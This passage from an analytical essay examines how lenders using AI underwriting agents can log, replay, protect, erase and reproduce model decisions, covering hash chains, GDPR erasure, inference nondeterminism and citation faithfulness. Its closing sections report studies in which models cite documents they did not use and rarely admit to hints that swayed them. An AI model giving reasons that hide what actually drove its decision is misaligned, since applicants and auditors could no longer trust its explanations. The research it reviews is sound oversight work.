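Workflow engines have done this kind of recording for years, mostly to survive crashes. Temporal, one of the best known, has developers separate the code that directs a job from the steps that do the work. The directing code must be deterministic, but the steps can include model calls. Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains that the engine appends the result of each step to a history. After a crash, it runs the directing code again and supplies the recorded results. Temporal (2025) gives the example of an AI travel agent that crashes after booking flights to Whistler. The history lets the restarted agent go on to look for hotels in Whistler, when it might otherwise book Japan as well. By the company's own account, OpenAI's coding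 agent Codex runs on its engine and handles millions of requests, by far the largest use of the technique among these systems.

A loan file would fit within Temporal's history limits. A successful model call adds three events to the history, so 82 updates and a decision produce a few hundred, and Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits* gives the limit as 51,200 events or 50 megabytes. Retention is a bigger concern. According to Suryadevara (2024), in *Introducing Workflow History Export*, the hosted service kept the history of a finished job for 30 days by default and 90 at most, so a lender has to export it to its own storage to keep it longer. Temporal doesn't guarantee to export jobs that finished before the customer turned the feature on, so turning it on after a regulator asks for a file may be too late.

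In *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the best measured evidence that a log can restore an agent. They interrupted agents with one deliberate fault in each of 197 tasks. An agent that held its session in a single running program lost the session every time, while their own system always rebuilt it from an append-only transcript without losing any records. The experiment tested recovery within minutes rather than an audit months later, but both depend on a complete transcript.

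### Ninety steps, played back

Srinivasan counts model calls because each one may return a different response on a rerun. If the lender has stored the responses, a replay can use them instead of calling the model again, and the chain will match every time, whether it has one step or ninety. His argument that rewritten memory prevents replay "by construction" therefore applies only when the model is called again.

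His projection needs recording too, because it varied between runs in his ten-run test. A lender that wants to show what the deciding model read must store the projection it produced that day. For playback, the lender can store either one memory per case or 82.

Storing every model response costs little. At Srinivasan's loosest budget of 13,381 characters per summary, 82 full-length summaries take up about 1.1 megabytes. Saving the prompts too roughly doubles that, because each one repeats the previous summary. A lender with a million applications of this size would need a little over two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

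Srinivasan's objection about cost and bugs is stronger against approval rules and dependency tracking than against saving text the software already has. Temporal saves this text for its customers as a side effect of crash recovery.

The projection still has two advantages. First, a reviewer has less to examine when something goes wrong. With 82 stored summaries, a simple text comparison can find the step where the income changed, and the reviewer can then read that step's input and output. But if the model changed $6,900 first to "about $7,000" and then to "within the limit", the reviewer has to read and judge several steps. Second, the projection is more accurate when space is tight. Recording would have preserved the mistakes that the running summary made at the smallest budget, without preventing any of them.

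### What playback cannot establish

Playback proves what the model returned, but not that the system would decide the same way again. Suppose the agent would refuse this applicant six times out of ten. Playback of January's run always ends in refusal, so it doesn't show that four runs in ten would end differently. A supervisor who wants to know whether the lender treats similar applicants alike has to run the model many times, which brings back the problems of nondeterminism.

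A lender can also play back only what it received. It can store the encrypted item from OpenAI's compaction and feed it back to the model, but an auditor who opens the log can't read the item. A lender that wants playback for audit has to keep its agent's memory in readable text.

### Protecting the log

Everything so far assumes that nobody has altered the log. "Append-only" often describes only how the software behaves, and the underlying file may be ordinary text. Malo and Qiu acknowledge that their log "can still be edited by hand". A lender facing a complaint has a motive to change $7,200 to $6,900 in an old summary, and playback would then reproduce the forged figure just as it would have reproduced the original.

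The usual protection is a hash chain. For each record x_k, the software computes

h_k = H(h_(k-1), x_k)

where H is the hash function and h_(k-1) is the hash stored with the previous record. Changing record 31 changes h_31 and every hash after it, so the stored values no longer fit. Blockchains link their blocks in the same way.

A chain alone won't stop an insider who controls the whole log, because that person can change record 31 and recompute the rest in under a second. Someone outside has to hold a copy of the final hash, so the lender could send h_82 to its external auditor on the day of the decision. The hash is a few dozen characters long and doesn't disclose the file. Six months later, the auditor can recompute the chain and check whether it still ends in the same value. Digital signatures also help if the people who run the log don't hold the signing key.

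ESAA's hash check compares the project's status with the log, so it catches edits to the status file but misses edits to the log if someone then rebuilds the status from it. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a later paper on shared memory for coding agents, separates operational auditability, which is enough to follow what happened in normal use, from forensic auditability, which has to withstand tampering. It claims only the operational kind and leaves hash chains, signatures and outside copies for a future version, if the field of use justifies them, as lending surely does.

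These measures show that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that it was true when written, so it matters who can write to the log. In L3M, only the surrounding software writes to the log, and the agent can reach it only through tools. Temporal is introducing a field that identifies the user or service behind each event. The engine fills it in from the caller's login, so the customer's code can't forge it.

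### The right to erasure

The strongest objection to permanent records is that European law may require the lender to destroy them. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when the firm no longer needs the data for its original purpose or when they withdraw the consent the firm relied on. A log that never deletes anything can't comply. L3M's log, for instance, survives even when the operator removes the agent it belongs to.

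Article 17 has an exception for data that a firm must process to meet a legal obligation, and another for data it needs for legal claims. An applicant therefore can't make a lender delete a file that the law still requires it to keep. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, notes in its report on a public consultation that rules against money laundering require firms to keep customer data for at least five years. After that, firms can delete the data unless another law prevents it (EDPB, 2026).

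The exception covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so Regulation B's retention period would not qualify by itself. It also covers only the data needed to meet the obligation. A lender can defend keeping the employer's letter and the memory behind the decision, but it would find it harder to defend keeping 81 intermediate summaries in case they become useful. Once the last retention period ends, the lender has to delete the data whether or not the applicant asks, because the GDPR doesn't allow firms to keep personal data longer than they need it.

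### The guidance on blockchains

No EU authority appears to have ruled on agent logs. The nearest official analogy is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The Board issued a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026, with very few changes according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The closest match to a bank's log is a chain that one organisation runs for itself, and parts of the guidelines don't apply to such a chain. But the EDPB still expects the organisation to assess whether it needs the chain, and suggests that the protective measures could be useful for any chain that holds personal data.

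The EDPB says that choosing a particular technology does not excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. In the consultation, some respondents argued that a blockchain's permanence overrides the duty to erase, and the EDPB attributed this to a misreading. A bank has even less of an excuse, because it controls its own log and chose to make it permanent. On a public blockchain, many independent parties hold copies, and no one can make them all delete a record.

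The guidelines strongly discourage storing personal data on a chain as plain text. They describe two main alternatives that would both work for an agent's log. The firm can encrypt the data before adding it, or keep the data in an ordinary database and add only a keyed hash, a fingerprint that no one can compute without a secret key. The key matters because short values are easy to guess. Anyone could hash every whole-dollar income up to $20,000 in a moment and see which one matches an unkeyed hash of "$6,900".

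### Destroying the key

Encryption lets the lender erase a record without removing it from the log. The lender creates a separate key for each application, encrypts every event and model response with that key before logging it, and stores the key elsewhere. When its duty to keep the file ends, the lender destroys the key. The log still has all its entries in order, but no one can read the entries for that application. If the software computed the hash chain from the encrypted text, the chain remains valid, so the lender can still prove that nobody has tampered with the remaining records.

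It is unclear whether this legally counts as erasure. In its response to the draft guidelines, Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked whether a hash becomes anonymous once someone destroys its secret key, and wrote that the guidance implied this but could be more explicit. Other respondents asked the Board to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but it declined. The final guidelines treat encryption as a security measure that can't entirely rule out a breach.

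In practice, deleting the key erases nothing if a copy survives in a backup. Keeping the text in an ordinary database and only a keyed hash in the log seems safer, since the lender can then delete the text as well as the key. This takes more engineering because the software has to keep the two stores consistent.

Either method limits later replay. If the lender erases only the employer's letter, the software can no longer rebuild the request it made at event 31, and a strict replay stops there. That limit is reasonable once the duty to keep the letter has expired. Before then, the lender would normally have grounds to refuse to erase the letter.

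### Deleting what the model derived

Erasing the letter doesn't erase the $6,900 figure, because the model copied it into the summary at event 31 and probably into each of the 51 summaries that followed. The software may also have stored each summary twice, once as a response and once in the next prompt. Saving everything creates more copies that the lender would have to find under Ding and colleagues' rule on deletion.

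| Where the figure is | How the lender can remove it |
|---|---|
| The employer's letter, and the later prompts and summaries | Destroy the application's key, if the software encrypted all of them with it |
| Embeddings in a search index | Delete the entries from the index |
| Copies held by the company that supplies the model | Request deletion, or wait for that company's retention period to end |
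| Exports and backups | Keep them encrypted with the same key, or delete them separately |
| A note shared with other applications | Trace it through recorded links, then rewrite or delete it |

A single key per application deals with most of this, because a summary of the file is erased along with the file. But it erases too much if only one person in the file has a right to erasure. A joint applicant who withdrew early might ask the lender to delete her data while the other applicant continues. The lender would then need a separate key for her documents, and would still have to find the later summaries that mention her.

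The links that Sharma and Shah recommend would make that search possible. If each summary lists its source texts, software can find everything derived from her payslip. In a running summary, though, each version is a source for the next, so the links lead to every later version, including those that no longer mention her. The lender could delete them all and lose most of its record of the remaining applicant's case, or have someone check them one by one. With Srinivasan's projection, the lender would have one derived memory to check and could build a new one from the remaining documents. Sharma and Shah also recommend that the system keep evidence of each deletion, so that an auditor who later finds a gap can tell a lawful erasure from a missing record.

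## Can a decision be reproduced months later?

To learn whether the agent would still refuse January's applicant, the lender has to call the model again instead of playing back its stored responses. The output may differ, even with the same file, the same instructions and the temperature set to zero.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Temperature zero removes the random choice between words, but the arithmetic that scores each candidate word can still vary. Computers do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4:

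(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the top line, each 4 is added to the large number separately, and rounding discards it. In the bottom line, the fours are added together first, so their sum is large enough to affect the rounded total. Real chips keep more digits, but each score involves a great many additions, so their order can still change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which eight numbers, added in random orders, produced 102 different totals.

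The order depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process many customers' requests together, in a batch, because this is faster. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up one request's sum from start to finish, which gives 1000 in the example. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. If one core has the 1000 and another has the two fours, the total is 1010. The number of other customers using the server therefore affects the rounding, even though no text passes between the requests.

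Such a small difference usually has no effect. It matters when two candidate words have almost equal scores, because rounding can then determine which one scores higher. Each word depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can change the rest of the text.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a server running a model returns exactly the same results when given exactly the same batch of requests. The results look random to a customer because they can change with the other requests in the batch, which the customer can't see or control. The lab also found that a common explanation, chip cores finishing in an unpredictable order, plays no part when a model answers requests.

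*Vosti* (2026) describes other server techniques that, like batching, can change the arithmetic: cutting long prompts into chunks, reusing stored work on text already processed, and drafting several words ahead for the model to check. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined the reuse of stored work by sending every request alone, so that the batch could not vary, and the answers still diverged. A replay in July could therefore differ from January's run just because the server had part of the prompt in its cache the first time.

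### Making a model repeat itself

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

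The remedy was to rewrite the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the change slows the software. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. The improved version therefore handled about 38% fewer requests per second than the ordinary software.

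Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added a repeatable mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, although *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the speed tests ran with the prompt cache turned off. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and can also repeat answers above temperature zero if the developer fixes the random seed. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide listed recent NVIDIA chips as a requirement, but the current version also lists older NVIDIA chips and hardware from AMD and Intel.

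The slowdown can affect customers who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could force the whole batch through the slower operations and cut its throughput by 56%. It proposes running everything at full speed, then checking only the requests that must be repeatable and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed size. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the Thinking Machines approach, and did best when many requests arrived at once and all of them had to be repeatable.

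*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) discusses which parts of such a system must be repeatable to meet a given governance requirement. A lender probably needs repeatability only for the calls that lead to a credit decision, and few lenders would mind if those calls took a third longer. The bigger obstacle is that these modes help only someone who controls the server, and a lender using Anthropic's public service doesn't control it.

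### Drift in financial tasks

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how often five models gave the same output when they repeated a financial task. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote client messages in a fixed format, and turned questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions on filings | Client messages | Database queries |
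|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that regulated firms should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They are wrong that larger models are inherently too variable, because Thinking Machines Lab had already made a 235-billion-parameter model give the same output 1,000 times by changing the software around it. The table shows how the tested models behaved on the services that ran them. It also shows that the task matters, since a database query leaves far less room for alternative wording than an answer about a 1.4-million-character filing.

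A small model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In Guo and Guo's tests, a Qwen model with twice as many parameters did no better than chance on long logs. Sixteen runs are also too few to show that a model is reliable enough for a long chain of calls. By the study's confidence intervals, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%.

### Eighty-two calls against one

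If each call repeats exactly with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n calls repeats exactly with probability pⁿ. Like the earlier estimate of 44% for 82 calls, this assumes that no later call corrects a difference.

| Chance that one call repeats exactly | Chain of 22 calls | Chain of 82 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| 99% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| 95% | 32.4% | 1.5% |

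For the 82-call chain to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat 99.94% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Srinivasan's claim that the chance of an identical replay falls exponentially with the length of the case.

The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if single calls nearly always repeat, and in the Feynman test they didn't. Since no answer appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. At that rate, a lender that needs exact repetition can't rely on either one call or 82.

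On a server with a repeatable mode, p is 1, and so is p⁸². A running summary would therefore be identical after 82 calls, as long as the surrounding code also behaved identically. A lender that needs an exact re-run needs this mode even for a single call, and in that mode the length of the chain doesn't affect whether the result repeats. Srinivasan replies that the commitment is practical when only one call has to be repeatable. This is a reasonable point about running time, because 82 calls on a slower server take much longer than one.

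The assumption that differences never disappear is also doubtful. If one summary says "Queens, New York" and another says "New York City", the next rewrite might shorten both to "New York". Differences in fact may be more persistent than differences in wording, because a dropped figure is harder to recover, as the mortgage file showed.

### Srinivasan's ten-run test

Srinivasan rebuilt each memory ten times at temperature zero, using Anthropic's public service. The test included three of the long cases and two short ones of 16 and 22 events. It measured whether the complete texts matched and, separately, how much their first 200 characters differed.

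| Case | Memory | Distinct texts in ten runs | Average difference in the first 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three long cases | Projection | 10 in each case | 0% |
| Short loan case | Projection | 6 | 3.6% |
| Short loan case | Running summary | 9 | 1.3% |
| Short claim case | Projection | 6 | 8.4% |
| Short claim case | Running summary | 5 | 0% |

In each long case, every projection came from a single call, and no two of the ten texts matched. A single call at temperature zero is therefore not enough for an exact replay on this service, as Srinivasan says.

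The test doesn't show that one call repeats better than many. The projection produced fewer distinct texts than the running summary on the short loan case (six against nine), but slightly more on the short claim case (six against five). If every call in the chain had been as variable as the projection call, the running summary should have produced ten distinct texts almost every time. Perhaps most of its updates changed very little, since the finished summaries were about two-thirds as long as the files. Some differences may also have disappeared in later calls. Srinivasan did not replay the running summary on the long cases, which would have tested an 82-call chain.

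Srinivasan expects drift to grow in proportion to the number of calls, and reports that the results are within a factor of ten of this. Proportional growth would have made the running summary's drift 16 or 22 times the projection's, but in the measurements of the first 200 characters it was smaller in both cases. Srinivasan attributes this to the large effect that one changed word has on the measure when a text is short, but that effect applies equally to both designs.

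In the long cases, the first 200 characters make up only 3% to 5% of the text. These openings matched perfectly while the complete texts all differed, so every difference came after the first 200 characters. Srinivasan describes the drift as single-digit tokens, but this measurement can't support that for the long cases. The ten projections might have differed only by a comma, or one might have omitted the employer's letter.

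The test also stops at the memory. It doesn't report whether the different texts contained the same income or led to the same decision.

### Same bytes, same facts, same decision

An exact match is the easiest kind to check, because software can compare two hashes. If a re-run on a repeatable server matches the stored text exactly, the lender has very probably archived the right model, software and inputs. An auditor can conclude almost nothing from a mismatch, because two correct answers can be worded differently, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

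Matching facts are closer to what an auditor of a single refusal needs. Khatchadourian and Franco test for them by comparing the cited sources and the numbers in two answers. They allow numbers to differ by up to 5%, based on the accounting practice of ignoring immaterial errors. In the mortgage file, the two incomes, $7,200 and $6,900, are 4.2% apart, so they would count as the same even though one leads to approval and the other to refusal. A lender should set the tolerance according to the threshold that decides the case.

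It matters most to the applicant that the decisions match, and this needs a separate check. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two answers can look alike but reach opposite conclusions, so it counts how often the decision flips.

An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two recent models three times on each of 100 invented cases, half alerts about suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. Agreement here means the share of runs that gave the most common result for a case.

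| Model | Agreement on the decision | Agreement on the exact lookups and actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 45.0% |

The agreement figures understate how often decisions changed, because a two-to-one split across three runs still counts as 67% agreement. If all the disagreements were two to one, the models changed their decision in roughly 15% and 17% of cases. Khatchadourian left the models at their default settings instead of temperature zero, so some of this variation was deliberate.

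In three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and escalated a data error to a person. In two of the runs, it searched the history and found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. In the other, it used a slightly different search phrase and found nothing. An auditor who compared only the decisions and tool names would have missed this difference.

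The reverse also happens. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports three cases in which a smaller GPT-OSS model called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

A lender would find a re-run more useful if it compared the main reasons and the figures that determined the decision, as well as the decision itself. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant in all ten re-runs of the same application, citing the debt ratio in six and a gap in employment in four. The decision is stable, but a supervisor would have good grounds to ask which reason was real.

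### When the model is gone

A lender that rents its model doesn't control how long the version it used stays available. Once the provider retires that version, the lender can't re-run either a projection or a running summary.

These periods can easily be too short for lending. If a lender had refused an application in April 2026 using the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Srinivasan tested, Regulation B would require it to keep the file until May 2028, when that version would be more than two and a half years old. *Replayable Financial Agents* used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and by July 2026 Khatchadourian's tests had moved to Claude Sonnet 5. Providers set retirement dates and can change them. A lender that intends to rely on re-execution should check whether its exact model version will be retired before the retention period ends and, if so, negotiate longer access.

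A model version's behaviour can also change before the version is retired, because the software that runs it can change while the name stays the same. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an error in compiled code, reported by Anthropic in September 2025, that caused Claude to produce anomalies at particular batch sizes. If a lender made a decision while the error was present and re-ran it after the repair, it would be testing a different system under the same name.

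Alternatively, the lender could run a model whose weights it can download and keep. Storage is a minor problem, since Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Preserving the rest of the system is harder. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a repeatable operation can give different results on another chip or another version of the software. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved test scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The lender would therefore have to archive the software along with the weights, and keep or rent the same type of chip for as long as it might need a re-run. It also could not use Claude or the leading GPT models, whose weights are not public.

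Local models can be very consistent on narrow work. Khatchadourian had Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reconcile financial records in a fixed sequence of four lookups, eight times for each of 50 cases. Apart from one case in which Qwen's answers had formatting errors, the decisions, lookups and final text were identical across the eight runs of each case. An underwriting agent that chooses its own steps would have more opportunities to vary.

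### How often would the decision flip?

No test has measured how often a decision changes when a lender rebuilds the memory from the original events and decides again, but several tests of memory systems come close. *SubtleMemory* (2026) rebuilt the memories of six systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, and asked the same questions again. Overall scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points, but between 4% and 9% of individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The share of changed answers is the relevant figure for lenders because they have to justify individual decisions.

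Other studies report only totals, which can hide changes that cancel out. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs at temperature zero differed by no more than 13 correct answers out of 1,540. *MEME* (2026) rebuilt four memories five times each and found overall accuracy just as steady. One system's accuracy varied much more when it was asked to list how a fact had changed over time, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. *MEME* attributes this to the varying number of model calls the system made per question. That fits Srinivasan's concern about chains of calls, though these calls came after the memory was complete.

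*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. Across different models, subjects and random seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 with model-written summaries and from 0.45 to 0.90 with embedding search, which involves no rewriting. These ranges combine several causes of variation, so they don't measure how often decisions flipped.

Part of the variation in all these tests may come from the grading. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models acting as judges reversed their own verdicts 2.8% or 7.9% of the time at temperature zero, depending on the model. This problem doesn't arise with loan decisions, because software can compare "approve" with "refuse" without a model acting as judge.

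A direct test would give the same files to four designs: the whole file, the projection, the running summary and a store that the model edits. All four would use the same deciding model, and the three compressed memories would have the same enforced length limit. The files should include borderline cases like the mortgage case. Srinivasan's cases are probably too clear-cut to produce many flipped decisions, since both designs decided them all correctly at the two larger budgets.

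Each run would rebuild the memory from the raw events and then make the decision. A second set of runs would repeat only the decision, using one finished memory, to measure how much the deciding model varies on its own. Any additional changes in the decision across the full runs would come from rebuilding the memory. Running both sets on a public service at different times of day, and again on a server that gives repeatable outputs, would separate the effect of server load from other causes.

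*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) offers a way to measure reproducibility. It submits each student's record ten times to each of several advice systems and counts how often the recommendation differs from the first one. Comparing every pair of runs would be safer, because the first run may be unusual. Each design also needs the same number of runs, because fewer runs make a system look more consistent. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will give the same answer in every run in 73% of cases with three runs, but in only 43% with eight.

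Detecting a difference between flip rates of 2% and 6% would take roughly 370 independent runs per design, and more if runs on the same file tend to agree. At Srinivasan's estimated costs for the tightest budget, 400 runs would cost about $66 for the running summary and $6 for the projection. If the summary flipped more often at a budget lenders would use, the number of calls would matter to applicants as well as auditors. If the two designs flipped equally often, Srinivasan's argument would apply to the cost of replay but not to its result.

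## Can a reason be traced back to its evidence?

Even if the lender could reproduce January's refusal exactly, it would still have to explain it. Suppose the explanation is that the applicant's debts were 43.5% of income, above the limit. A reviewer checking this has to connect the employer's letter to the income figure in the agent's memory, and that figure to the refusal. The memory's design greatly affects how easily the reviewer can connect the letter to the figure, but it has much less effect on whether anyone can tell why the model refused.

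### From the letter to the summary

A running summary can keep a figure correct but lose its source. For example, the income entry in the mortgage file might change as follows.

| Summary after | Entry on income | What a reader can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Event 31, the employer's letter | "Income $6,900 per employer's letter (event 31); form gave $7,200" | The figure, its source and the correction |
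| Event 40, a bank statement | "Verified income $6,900" | The figure |
| Event 58, a credit report | "Income $6,900, debts $3,000, ratio 43.5%" | The calculation |
| Event 82, the last document | "Ratio 43.5%, above limit" | The result |

The source disappears at event 40, when the model shortens the entry to make room for the bank statement. Every version is accurate, so a test that only checks the figures would pass them all. The model has also added the word "verified", and a later reader can't tell who verified the income or how.

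A reviewer who still has the documents can search them for "6,900" and find the letter. If the bank statement also shows a deposit of $6,900, the search returns both documents but doesn't show which one the model relied on. A search for "43.5%" returns nothing, because that number first appeared in the summary. If the lender saved every version of the summary, the reviewer can settle this by comparing them.

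Few researchers have worked on this problem. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 88 address auditing in some way, while 269 address retrieval. They argue that once a model drops an entry's source during compression, no later stage can recover it, so an auditor can only inspect the entry's current value. This is true if only the summary survives. If the lender kept the documents, the reviewer can often guess the source, but that guess would be weak evidence in a dispute.

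### Damage from repeated rewriting

Rewriting a memory can also destroy its content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls context collapse. An agent worked through the AppWorld benchmark while a model rewrote the agent's memory in full at every step. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without such a memory.

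This is one case study, and most memories probably decline more gradually. Zhang and colleagues propose ACE, which stores memory as separate entries with identifiers. The model writes small additions and ordinary code merges them, so one bad model call can't replace the whole memory. The identifiers also let the agent report which entries it found useful. But they identify only the entries, so a lender would still need to link each entry to its source document.

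*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* separates the causes of the decline. GPT-5.4 solved a series of visual puzzles and saved lessons from them, under different restrictions on how it could change its memory. These are the scores after 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
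| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

In the table, banning rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier entries as well raised it by another 20. The model seems to have been misled largely by reading its own earlier mistakes, so the table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. A running summary is exposed to both problems, because the model reads the old summary each time and then replaces it.

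Another test in the same paper supports Srinivasan's approach of building memory in a single pass. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in the test without any memory, and did so again with a memory it had built from the whole set at once. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, even though it had the correct solutions at every step. The damage in a loan file could well be smaller, because the model has to generalise more to write lessons about puzzles than to record facts about a borrower.

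Links from memory entries to their sources can limit the damage from wrong entries if the agent uses them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures by an agent with memory on tasks it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model attributed 52% of the failures to a memory entry that the agent had followed, most often because the entry was wrong. In one household task, the memory contained a rule that the job was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The model had drawn this rule from the record of an earlier task, but that record contradicted the rule.

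The WikiTrace system links every lesson to a summary and the full record of the earlier task. The agent can open either one when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. When rerun without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time, so chance accounts for many such failures. In three of the test environments, the agent opened the sources in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% at hard ones. The links therefore make it possible to check a lesson, but the agent often doesn't, and the lesson remains the model's interpretation of what happened.

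### Two calls or ninety

Srinivasan counts how many model calls an auditor would have to inspect for one of the long test cases. A running summary requires 83 to 97 calls, one for each event and one for the decision, while the projection requires two.

Auditing the updates does take more reading, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. At the tightest budget, the inputs and outputs of 82 updates come to roughly 250,000 characters, about nine times the 28,000 or so in a projection and the log behind it. An auditor with a question about one figure could also go straight to the update that changed it, whereas checking whether a projection overlooked something requires reading the entire log.

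Fewer calls make the record of sources more reliable, because a projection can't lose the source in a later rewrite, but they don't make the stated reason for the decision more truthful. Both designs end with one call in which a model reads the memory and decides, and the model can misreport its reasons whether that memory took one call to build or 82.

The projection's citations also need checking, because none of Srinivasan's four quality measures tests whether the event numbers are right. "$6,900 (event 13)" would get full marks for factual precision even if the figure came from event 31. Because the log includes the agent's own inferences, a citation could also lead to an earlier note by the agent instead of a document. Simple software can catch some of these errors by checking that the cited event is an outside document and contains the text "6,900".

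### Citations the model did not use

That software would confirm that a citation is correct, meaning that the document supports the claim. A citation is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree.

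Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a question and five passages, and told it to cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still among the passages.

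The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None of them was clearly more faithful, and the test was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points.

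A loan file has many such repeated phrases. An underwriter may quote a figure from the employer's letter in an email, and the agent may then copy it into a note. If the agent cites the email, the reviewer will find the figure there, but the email is only a copy of what the letter says. If the underwriter mistyped the figure, checking the email won't reveal the error.

van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which affected the citation. The model relied heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document. The signals at the point where it produced the answer were not among the most decisive. By strengthening the components involved in citing, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost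 no effect on the answers. In this model, then, citing is at least partly a separate process from answering. The study used short questions about single facts, so it may not describe how a larger model handles a loan file.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions. All these models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may cite more faithfully, but a lender shouldn't assume so without testing its own model.

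### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasoning has the same weakness. Researchers often test for it by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model admits to using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. In a loan file, the hint might be an underwriter's remark that the applicant "seems risky". The agent could be swayed by the remark and still give the debt ratio as its reason.

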